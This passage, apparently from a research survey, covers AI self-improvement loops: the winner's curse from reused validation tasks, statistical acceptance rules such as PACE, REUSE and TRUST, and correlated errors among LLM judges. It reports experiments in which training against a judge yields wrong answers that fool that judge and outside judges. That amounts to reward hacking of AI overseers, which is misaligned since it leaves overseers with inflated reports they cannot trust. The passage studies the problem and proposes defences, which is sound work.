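This is about 4.2 for 99 proposals, 2.9 for 25 and 6.5 for 1,000. Most acceptances come early and later ones are rare, a pattern that could easily be mistaken for a search approaching the best achievable result.

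The reported gain is the highest of the N + 1 scores minus the starting score. The error in the starting score averages zero, so the expected gain is the expected maximum of N + 1 errors. For 100 normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, this is 2.51σ. In an audit on tasks not used for selection, the gain would average zero.

Consider a test of 200 pass-or-fail tasks on which every candidate has a true pass rate of 50%. The standard deviation of a score is

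√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

After 99 useless proposals, the expected false gain is 2.51 times the standard error of a score, or about 8.9 points, so the loop would report a rise from 50% to about 59%. With 1,000 proposals, the false gain would be about 11.5 points. Halving the false gain would take four times as many tasks.

These figures assume independent errors, but real loops usually score every candidate on the same tasks. If the 200 tasks happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, and this shared luck cancels out when the loop compares two candidates. Only tasks on which they get different results can separate them. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the false gain shrinks to about

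2.51σ√(1 − ρ).

Independent candidates with a 50% pass rate would differ on about 100 of the 200 tasks. If they differ on only 25, ρ is 0.75 and the false gain halves to about 4.4 points. If they never differ, the loop accepts nothing. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore treat their result as a reference point, not a limit on what real loops can do. They suggest estimating the false gain in a particular loop by running it with shuffled feedback or with proposals that can't help.

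### How large is the effect in real loops?

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each of up to 20 rounds, the model wrote four new versions. The loop scored them on a selection set that stayed the same in every round, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. They then compared the final score on that set with accuracy on 600 held-out tasks. They preregistered the main hypotheses and ran each of four combinations of model and task eight times.

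The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy with 16 tasks in the selection set, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256. On a set of banking questions, one combination came close to the null loop. Its 16-task score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it started.

The noise also reduced real progress in some cases. On a question-classification task, the smaller model gained 13.7 points on held-out data with 16 selection tasks and 24.2 points with 256. On school mathematics, the larger selection set made no clear difference, and no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points.

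These prompts started from a single sentence, which is rare for commercially useful prompts, so Hu and Tang also gave a newer model a competent instruction to improve. In the first four runs with 16 tasks, the loop's reported gains averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while the held-out changes were −2.2 and 0. They found the same pattern in GEPA, an established prompt optimizer. With 16 validation tasks, GEPA's gain on the banking questions was 18.8 points in validation but only 1.2 points on held-out data.

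Later candidates also have to beat a lucky incumbent's inflated score on the same tasks, which has the effect of an added acceptance margin. This may block some harmful changes, but it may also keep a better candidate from replacing a mediocre incumbent. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their results are consistent with it, but they did not isolate it as the cause.

Measuring the winner a second time can correct the reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and a late incumbent on 64 tasks that the loop had never used for selection. This required a tenth more evaluation in a 16-task loop and removed the average bias in the reported gain. The typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still as large as many real gains.

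The new tasks are essential. In the sorting library, timing the winning patch again on the same 40 arrays would average out delays from a busy machine, but it would not correct for luck in which arrays the benchmark contains.

### Why does an accept-or-reject answer leak information?

A validator that hides its scores and returns only a decision still leaks information about its test answers, though more slowly. For example, a validator might have 200 secret yes-or-no questions and report only whether a set of answers got more than half of them right. A proposer with no knowledge of the subject submits 100 sheets of random answers. The sheets that pass are slightly more than half right by luck, and reversing every answer on the failed sheets makes those slightly more than half right on average too. The proposer then takes a majority vote on each question across all 100 sheets. The resulting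 sheet gets about 71% of the secret questions right, but the proposer would still average 50% on new ones.

This is a version of an attack that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt describe in *The Ladder* (2015). An ordinary loop can have the same effect without anyone intending it, because it builds new candidates from those that passed and abandons those that failed. Over many rounds, the candidates can come to fit the particular validation tasks even though the proposer never sees them.

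Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish the reuse of validation tasks from two simpler problems in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*. Choosing the best of several candidates in one round favours lucky scores, and testing over many rounds gives more chances for a mistake. Both problems would occur even if every round used new tasks. Standard corrections for multiple tests can handle them by demanding stronger evidence, but they assume that nobody used the validation tasks to shape the candidates, which is no longer true when tasks are reused.

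Two methods from 2015 limit what each answer reveals about the held-out data. *The reusable holdout*, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, describes an algorithm that lets an analyst ask repeated questions about a held-out set. For each question, the algorithm compares the result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the difference is within a threshold, it returns the training result, which reveals little about the held-out data. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. It can give only a fixed number of these noisy answers.

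Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best score by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that score. Small lucky gains therefore give competitors no feedback to build on.

In practice, reuse often causes less overfitting than the worst-case theory predicts. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that this was true in studies of ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, and of Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. When researchers built a new ImageNet test set in 2019, accuracy fell, but the models that led on the old set generally still led on the new one. If years of reuse had produced the old ranking by luck, the order should have changed.

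Correlated errors may be part of the reason, since similar models tend to fail on the same photographs. The size of the test set also helps, because the usual ImageNet evaluation set has 50,000 photographs. The results are less reassuring for improvement loops with small test sets, such as the 100 questions in Nakajima's loop or the 19 held-out cases in PROCTOR's largest suite.

### Acceptance rules built for loops

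Recent acceptance rules use a statistical test for each decision. The candidate and the incumbent run on the same tasks, and acceptance requires evidence that the difference in their results is more than luck.

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) turns the comparison into a betting game. The rule ignores tasks on which both versions succeed or both fail. It starts with a balance of 1 and bets half its balance that the candidate will win each remaining task. A win multiplies the balance by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the candidate if the balance reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins.

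If the candidate is no better, the bets have no expected profit, so a stake that starts at 1 has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds however often the loop checks the stake, so the test can stop as soon as the stake reaches 20.

Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen models with 40 reused questions. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it was the only large improvement available. The usual "greedy" rule, which accepts any higher score, made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of those changes failed to raise accuracy on a separate set of 120 questions. PACE accepted only the real improvement. But for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules produced the same 57-point gain, so the extra changes did little harm there.

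In another experiment with no large improvement available, greedy loops accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run.

PACE's guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 100 useless candidates could still accept up to five on average. The guarantee also does not account for a proposer that has adapted to the reused questions.

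Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set a limit for the whole run. They replace the proof required by Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with a statistical test on data drawn after the candidate is final. Let δ be the permitted chance of accepting even one candidate that is no better than its incumbent. One option is to give the k-th test an error limit of

δ / [k(k + 1)].

With δ = 5%, the first test gets a limit of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. The limits never add up to more than 5%, however many tests follow, and failed tests count toward that total too.

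Wu and colleagues demonstrated the rule on an image classifier. The first candidate gained 11.7 points on development data and 11.9 on 25,000 confirmation draws, so the loop accepted it. The second gained 0.43 points on development data, and a greedy rule would have accepted it. But in the confirmation comparisons where the two versions differed, it won 401 and lost 405, so the loop rejected it.

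In a larger set of simulated runs that tuned settings for a numerical integration program, a rule based on eight comparisons accepted at least one bad change in 76.5% of runs. The statistical Gödel machine accepted none and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. A simpler rule with a 5% error limit for each test also accepted no bad changes and used fewer evaluations than the Gödel machine, so this experiment does not show that an error limit for the whole run was necessary.

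Fresh data for every test can be expensive. REUSE, a rule proposed by Sun and colleagues, lets a loop keep using one fixed set of validation tasks. The proposer is told only which candidate, if any, won each round, so a given sequence of decisions leads to the same next candidates whatever the tasks contain. An ordinary test is therefore valid for each possible sequence, and REUSE divides its allowed error probability among all of them.

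With K candidates per round, the number of possible sequences that contain p acceptances before round t is

C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ,

where C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to choose which rounds had an acceptance. REUSE gives each comparison an error limit of

δₜ,ₚ = α / [t(t + 1)(p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹],

where α is the permitted chance of any false acceptance in the run. With eight candidates per round and α = 5%, a candidate in round 1 needs at least 10 wins if it has no losses. In round 100, after three acceptances, it needs at least 52. (REUSE reserves part of the limit for estimating the size of the gain, so the real requirements are slightly higher.) The error limit falls by a factor of about four trillion between those rounds, but the evidence required rises only about fivefold.

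Sun and colleagues tested REUSE in a loop where a language model tuned a program that predicts forest types from terrain data. They ran each rule 30 times, with 200 rounds per run. With 2,000 validation examples, REUSE made no false acceptances, while the worst existing rule made 89, or 20.7% of all its acceptances.

However, the final systems were almost equally good. REUSE gained 7.02 points, and a greedy rule gained 7.04 despite making 75 false acceptances. The greedy rule overstated its gain by only 0.43 points because 2,000 examples leave little noise. In this case, REUSE's main advantage was a trustworthy record of which changes helped.

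### How TRUST decides what to accept

Gao and colleagues argue that preventing every false acceptance is too strict. Their rule, TRUST, limits the share of accepted changes that cause an unacceptable loss. In their experiments, a loss of at least 10 percentage points was unacceptable, and the permitted share was 30% on average. Their proof therefore doesn't limit how many accepted changes cause smaller losses, although they also count these as failures in the experiments.

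**The error budget.** Let q be the permitted share, Bₜ the budget left before round t, and Rₜ₋₁ the number of changes accepted so far. TRUST spends a fraction ρₜ of the remaining budget, and the error limit for the round's test is

αₜ = ρₜ Bₜ (Rₜ₋₁ + 1),

up to a fixed maximum. By default, the rule spends the same amount in every round. With q = 0.30 and 30 rounds, this is 0.01. The first test therefore has a 1% error limit. After four acceptances, the limit is 5%, because one bad change among five is a smaller share than one out of one.

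A language model can adjust ρₜ after reading the proposed change and the results of earlier rounds, to give promising candidates an easier test. It must set ρₜ before the new test begins and within the remaining budget, so a poor choice can waste the budget but can't invalidate the guarantee.

**The sequential evidence.** TRUST then compares the candidate and the incumbent on tasks drawn at random from a reused pool. For each task, let Y be 1 if the candidate wins outright, 0.5 if the two tie and 0 if it loses. Partial scores give values in between. A candidate that is exactly 10 points worse would average 0.45. As in PACE, the evidence M starts at 1, and each task multiplies it by

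1 + η(Y − u)/u,

where η is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, and u is the average that an unacceptable candidate should not exceed. TRUST accepts the candidate if M reaches 1/αₜ, which is 100 for a 1% limit. If the round's tasks run out first, the incumbent stays.

Ties count slightly in the candidate's favour because they are evidence against a 10-point loss. With u = 0.46 and η = 0.5, a candidate that tied on every task would reach 100 after 109 tasks, so TRUST can accept a change that has no effect.

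For a task that the loop has not used before, u is 0.45. Candidates may do better on reused tasks than on new ones, so TRUST raises u by up to an amount β for reused tasks. The proof's key assumption is that reuse never raises an unacceptable candidate's average Y by more than β. Gao and colleagues set β to 0.01, which allows for a 2-point distortion in the difference between the candidate's and incumbent's scores.

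Under this assumption, an unacceptable candidate passes with probability at most αₜ. If it passes, it is one of at least Rₜ₋₁ + 1 accepted changes, so it adds at most 1/(Rₜ₋₁ + 1) to the share of unacceptable changes among accepted changes. The expected addition is therefore at most αₜ/(Rₜ₋₁ + 1), the amount TRUST deducts from the budget. These deductions total at most q, so the expected share of unacceptable changes is also at most q.

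Gao and colleagues give no method for estimating β from data. In Hu and Tang's greedy loops, the incumbent's score was inflated by about 7 points with 64 reused tasks and 2 points with 256. TRUST's experiments used 200 tasks. TRUST looks at the difference between two versions rather than the score of one, so the quantities are not the same, but the comparison suggests that 2 points leaves little room for error.

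Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with other rules on two question-answering benchmarks and one coding benchmark, using two models. They ran each of the six benchmark-model pairs five times, with 30 rounds per run, and judged each accepted change on a test set that the loop never used. Under the greedy rule, 45.59% of accepted changes brought no improvement or made the system worse, compared with 2.78% under TRUST.

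These are the averages over the six combinations:

| Acceptance rule | Final gain | Accepted changes that did not improve the system | Improving candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| Statistical Gödel machine (Hoeffding test) | 2.8 points | 0% | 0.6% |
| Statistical Gödel machine (Bernstein test) | 0 points | 0% | 0% |
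| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 14.3% |

PACE accepted an even smaller share of bad changes than TRUST, so TRUST's advantage over PACE comes from the improvements it keeps. TRUST's final gain was only slightly larger than the greedy rule's, and the greedy rule did better in two of the six combinations. But true performance was much steadier under TRUST, where the largest fall during a run averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5 points under the greedy rule.

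The reported averages and standard errors imply that the 2.78% comes entirely from two of the 30 TRUST runs, and that the other 28 made no bad acceptances. There is also little evidence so far that the language model's advice helps. In the one combination where Gao and colleagues removed it, the final score fell from 44.9% to 43.8%, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

### What do strict rules cost?

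TRUST rejected about 86% of the candidates that would have improved the system. It still ended with a good score, probably because a few large improvements supplied most of the gain. Strict rules do worst when progress depends on many small improvements, because it takes many tasks to distinguish a small effect from noise.

Wu and colleagues calculated how often their test would accept a simulated change with an average gain of 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1. With up to 512 observations and a 5% error limit, it would accept the change 29% of the time. By the tenth test in a run, the error limit has fallen to 0.045% and the chance of acceptance to 5%. Even the best possible test with the 0.045% limit and the same number of observations would accept the change less than 15% of the time.

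How a rule divides its 5% error budget also matters. Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with a rule that splits the budget evenly among all 1,600 possible comparisons in a run. With 2,000 examples, neither rule made a false acceptance, but REUSE gained 7.02 points and the even split gained only 2.35. REUSE assigns more of the budget to the early rounds, when large improvements are probably easier to find. With 10,000 examples, the even split gained 6.90 points and nearly caught up.

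Hu and Tang found no overall benefit from stricter acceptance rules in their loops. One rule chose the best candidate on half of the selection tasks and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 tasks, this rule scored 1.6 points lower than the greedy rule on average, a difference that could be due to chance. A standard paired test at the 5% level scored 7.4 and 12.3 points lower on question classification for the two models they tried.

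Differences between the loops could explain the apparent conflict with TRUST's results. With sixteen tasks, only a very large gain can be detected reliably, so a strict test mostly blocks progress. TRUST had a pool of 200 tasks, a proposer that could change the agent's memory and workflow as well as its prompt, and a tolerance for small losses. A strict rule seems most useful when there are enough tasks to detect a real improvement and a bad change would be hard to undo.

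### When the harm appears after the next update

A score that is accurate when an update is accepted can still miss the update's later effects. Dutta, Sneha and colleagues (2026), in *Third Eye*, studied models that train on their own corrected answers. Updating such a model changes its current performance and also the next batch of training data, which the updated model will write.

In each run, the model produced three candidate updates, each using two of the model's own corrected solutions that had passed an answer check or a set of code tests. Dutta and colleagues chose the best candidate on one set of tasks and scored it on another, so the winner's curse did not inflate the result. They then trained every candidate, including the two not chosen, once more on corrections it had written itself. The score was the average change in accuracy on the target task, on harder or different problems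 of the same kind, and on general knowledge.

Across Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, the selected update looked neutral, with an average change of +0.02 points from the original model. After one more update, the change was −1.76 points, a drop of 1.78 points (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 2.88).

Most of it came from Llama, which went from +0.28 to −3.16, while Qwen barely changed. Two other models were already more than 3 points worse after the first update and then declined further. The result for a fifth, Qwen3-8B, was inconclusive.

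The training method was harmful from the start, but choosing the best candidate made it look neutral. The average over all three candidates was already −0.69 points after the first update. The follow-up experiments could not show that the first update caused the later loss, because applying the same training method a second time may simply do more harm. Other methods may not show the same decline, since two examples are very little data for an update.

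For a loop that changes a model's weights, the practical remedy is to train a promising candidate for one more round before accepting it, then compare the result with the original model on separate tasks. This requires at least one extra training run per candidate. None of the statistical rules above includes such a test, because they compare the candidate and the incumbent only as they are when the decision is made.

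## Do separate evaluators make separate mistakes?

Two judges that each accept 10% of bad candidates let 1% past both if their mistakes are independent, but 5.5% if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. For two judges with the same false-positive rate p and a correlation ρ between their mistakes,

share accepted by both = p² + ρp(1 − p),

which here is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. Of the bad candidates that the first judge accepts, the second accepts 55% instead of 10%. It misses more than half of the mistakes it is there to catch, although its error rate on its own is still only 10%. Testing each judge separately would not reveal the problem.

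Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If n judges' errors have an average correlation ρ, the panel is worth

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent votes, because the average of n correlated votes varies as much as the average of n_eff independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, two judges are worth 1.3 independent votes and ten are worth 1.8. No number of judges is worth more than 1/ρ, which in this case is 2.

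### What a validator inherits from the evaluator

These calculations treat bad candidates as a random sample. In an improvement loop, the search has already favoured candidates that score well with the evaluator, so any bias in the evaluator becomes concentrated in the candidates that reach the validator. Chen, Zhu and Zheng work out what happens if the validator shares that bias. They split the evaluator's error into a systematic part b(c), such as a preference for long answers, and random noise ε(c):

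evaluator's score = u(c) + b(c) + ε(c)

validator's score = u(c) + λb(c) + ξ(c).

As before, u(c) is the candidate's true quality. The validator has its own noise, ξ(c), and λ is the fraction of the evaluator's bias that the validator shares. λ is 0 if the validator's errors are unrelated to that bias, and 1 if the validator is the same judge as the evaluator, used in the same way.

Now subtract the starting system's score from the final system's. If the validator's noise averages zero for every system the loop could select, it drops out, leaving

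expected validated gain − expected true gain = λ × (expected rise in b).

Suppose a loop makes an assistant's answers 4 points better and also makes them longer, which adds 6 points of bias to the evaluator's score. Ignoring noise, the evaluator measures a gain of 10 points. A validator with λ = 0.5 measures 7, and one with λ = 0 measures the true 4. More held-out tasks would make the figure of 7 more precise but not bring it closer to 4. New tasks can remove the winner's curse, which comes from noise, but not a bias that both roles share.

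The overstatement can also grow as the loop runs. If every accepted change raises the bias by at least δ and nothing lowers it, each accepted change adds at least λδ to the overstatement of the validated gain.

Finding λ is difficult. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that the model family does not determine it, because judges from different families can share a bias, and two copies of one model may share less of it if they are prompted differently. Estimating λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as an executable test, a panel of experts with measured agreement, or a fixed set of labelled answers. A single number is also a simplification, since a validator might share the evaluator's preference for length but not for confident wording.

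Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite two self-improving systems in which the graders were not clearly independent. In RSIAgent, the internal verifier passed work that failed the official rubric. In MASS, one model acted as agent, evaluator and optimizer. Another model wrote the synthetic tasks and was also one of the two external judges. MASS improved on the tasks that models graded, but its results were flat on two benchmarks with executable tests. A shared bias would produce this pattern, although the executable benchmarks may simply measure different skills.

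### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers faced the same problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. The system's expected reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with 27 students at two American universities.

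Each student wrote a Pascal program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students all received the same specification and 15 worked examples, with instructions not to discuss the project. Every program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because using the same set for all of them might have filtered out faults the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on another million tests and compared their results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

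The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates imply that two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

The shared faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, several students forgot one of the two angles at which the points do. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 tests and another to fail 37. The first program also failed all 37 of those tests.

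About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so a single teacher or course is unlikely to explain them. The most experienced real-time programmer also made several of these mistakes, so experience did not prevent them either.

The experiment covered one problem, and none of the programs was much longer than 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that the method fails. Some supporters of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

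### How alike are the mistakes of language models?

When two language models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models gave the same answer to 60% of the questions that both got wrong. Random choices among the wrong answers would match 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the agreement rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

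Choosing models from different companies made only a modest difference to how often their errors matched. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs. A one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

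Kim and colleagues also used the strongest model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. The judge overrated weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. In an improvement loop, a judge like this could accept bad candidates early and block good ones once the proposer had become better than the judge.

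Good models agree often simply because they are usually right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The observed agreement is the chance that the two models choose the same option when each samples its answer from its own probabilities. The chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would, and a positive κ means they make similar mistakes.

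Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Llama was the more accurate of the two on the multiple-choice version, with 51% correct compared with 41%. The correlation between similarity and score, controlling for accuracy, ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Self-preference therefore seems to be part of a broader preference for answers like the judge's own.

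Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Some of that agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since two good models would give the same correct answer to a mislabelled question and both be marked wrong. The models tested are also more than a year older than current ones.

### Newer tests of voting and panels

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, using the original specification. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On 429 of a million further tests, two or more programs failed together, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The shared failures appeared across different agents and languages.

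Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures on the million tests, from 387 for a single program to 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. This result may partly reflect the quality of the individual programs, because two flawless programs always outvote a faulty third.

Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults they studied came from ambiguity or errors in the specification, whereas Ron and colleagues trace most of the agents' faults to parts of the same specification that are ambiguous or especially hard to implement. Agents may misread passages that the students understood, but a passage that is hard to implement can also cause shared mistakes without being ambiguous.

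Model judges show a similar loss of independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth 2.2 independent votes. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

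Even when all nine judges agreed, which happened on 319 of the 1,000 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Nine independent judges would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Better ways of combining the votes, such as giving more weight to accurate judges, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of an independent panel.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the result does not depend entirely on these items. On a separate benchmark, where the nine judges chose the better of two responses, they were worth only 2.0 independent votes.

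*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.5 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling online products, used 21 combinations of model and prompt that were worth about 2.6. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and a vote among 15 models did worse than the best single model.

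| Study | Panel | Worth in independent votes | Panel compared with its best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, main dataset | 9 judges | 2.2 | 72.0% and 71.8% correct |
| Kohli, second dataset | 9 judges | 2.4 | 77.7% and 84.2% correct |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 judges | 3.5 | Not compared here |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 model and prompt combinations | 2.6 | Panel better than every member |
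| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 models | Not reported | 84.3% and 90.5% correct |

A panel can still be a sensible choice when nobody knows which judge is best, because finding out requires a set of correct answers to check the judges against. Voting can also discard correct answers. In the legal study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

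### Where shared errors come from

Language models learn from overlapping text, so they can pick up the same misconceptions and gaps. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same architecture agreed more on errors, but did not measure the effect of training data separately. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that shared errors could not be explained simply by model family, prompt style or training seed. Changing one of these may therefore reduce shared errors without eliminating them.

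**A shared misreading of the specification.** Suppose the sorting library's documentation says "sort orders by date" but not how to arrange orders from the same day. The proposer and the model that writes the hidden tests may both assume that the sequence doesn't matter. A patch that shuffles those orders then passes, even if the two models come from different companies and never share a file. A person who knows how customers use the library would have to catch the mistake.

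An agent that forgets about empty arrays when it writes a patch will probably forget them when it writes the tests. The tests then confirm that the patch does what the agent intended, which may not be what users need. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe SpecForge, a system whose model generates tests to guide the search. The final evaluation instead uses correct tests that are withheld from the search.

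**Shared context.** Two judges can make the same mistake because they read the same misleading material, such as a proposer's confident explanation of a faulty patch. In Google's co-scientist, all the agents receive a summary of criticisms, which could have the same effect. The candidate itself is also shared, and it can influence a judge that reads it before working out its own answer.

### Wrong answers that fool several judges

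In Zhou's self-play experiment, a search optimized against a judge that could be influenced in this way. Training a model on its own verdicts raised its judge's pass rate from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%.

To test whether other judges would catch these errors, Zhou gave the answers to models from two other families and to larger Qwen models, none of which had taken part in the training. The table shows how many wrong answers each judge accepted on the full test set.

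| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% | 55% |

The 55% figure for the unanimous panel comes from the most favourable of three runs; the three runs averaged 65%. Training had changed which answers the judges accepted. Of the 255 answers that newly passed all three judges, 117 had previously passed none of them.

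Correlation between the three judges explains only part of why so many wrong answers passed. Before training, independent judges with the same individual error rates would have jointly accepted about 24% of wrong answers, while the real panel accepted 44%. After training, independent judges would have accepted 47%, compared with the actual 55%. The larger problem by then was that every judge had become easier to fool. Training against one judge had raised the error rates of judges not used in training, as in the coupled-audit result when λ is above zero.

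When Zhou added the other judges to the training signal, rewarding only answers that all three accepted, the share of wrong answers passing the panel rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. The share of wrong answers accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel also rose, from 56% to 85%.

The same thing can happen without any training. A small Qwen model wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 coding problems, and the loop kept whichever solution the model's own judge rated highest. With one solution per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the pass rate on hidden unit tests. With 16 to choose from, the gap grew to 59 points, while the hidden-test pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. An improvement loop that generates many patches and keeps the highest-rated one can have the same problem.

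Repeating the training experiment with Gemma as both proposer and judge gave a less consistent result. The judge's pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two, while accuracy did not clearly improve in any run. The training loop therefore does not always exploit the judge's weakness, but it can do so with Gemma as well as Qwen.

### Why another vote cannot fix a shared preference

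Zhou explains the panel's failure with a simple model in which s is how plausible a wrong answer looks and qᵢ(s) is the chance that judge i accepts it. Zhou assumes that qᵢ(s) never falls as s rises and that, for a given s, the judges' verdicts are independent.

For example, suppose half of all wrong answers look weak and half look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 30% of the weak ones and 95% of the convincing ones. Each judge's overall false-positive rate is then 62.5%. If the judges' errors were independent across all wrong answers, a panel that required unanimity would accept 0.625³, or 24%, of them. If their errors are independent only within each group, the panel accepts 2.7% of the weak answers and 86% of the convincing ones, an average of 44%. If a search produces only convincing wrong answers, the panel accepts 86% of them.

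The same reasoning applies to a majority vote, a weighted vote with positive weights, or any other rule under which an extra "accept" can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. If all the judges accept, any such rule that can accept at all must accept too. The chance of acceptance is therefore at least

q₁(s) × q₂(s) × … × qₙ(s),

which approaches 1 as every judge becomes almost certain to accept. Changing the threshold from two votes to three can reduce mistakes on weak answers, but it can't stop answers that convince everyone.

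The proof assumes that all the judges respond to the same kind of plausibility. One judge that reliably rejects convincing errors can protect a panel that must agree unanimously to accept. In Zhou's experiment, Llama's false-positive rate after training was only 57%, and it accounts for most of the panel's remaining protection. The proof doesn't apply to a validator that runs the program, checks a proof or looks up a measurement, because it can reject a patch however good the patch looks.

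### Making the judge answer first

The most effective remedy in Zhou's experiments was to have the judge write its own answer first and accept the candidate only if the two matched. The false-positive rate was 1.2%, compared with 71.9% when the judge was instructed to solve the problem independently.

The reason is that matching a wrong answer requires the judge to make a mistake of its own. Provided that the judge's answer does not depend on the candidate,

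false-positive rate ≤ 1 − (judge's accuracy when solving the problem itself).

Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these problems when allowed to reason, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 7%. Under the other instruction it was 71.9%, about ten times that limit. Although the judge was instructed to solve the problem independently, it evidently had not, and the candidate had influenced its answer.

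The limit holds even when judges make the same mistakes. If a judge is wrong on 7% of the problems and matches the candidate's wrong answer on 87% of those, as the models in the Colombian study might, it still accepts only about 6% of wrong candidates. Shared errors can bring the acceptance rate for wrong candidates close to the limit, but not above it.

The 1.2% figure represents roughly one mistaken acceptance, because only about 90 of the 128 answers were wrong. But a larger test supports it. When the judge solved all 1,319 test problems without seeing the candidates, it accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. The method also worked with a Llama judge, which accepted 3.5% of wrong answers after committing to its own answer.

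Zhou then took the training signal from the judge that solved problems without seeing the candidates. Over three runs, that judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented false progress, but accuracy still did not improve much.

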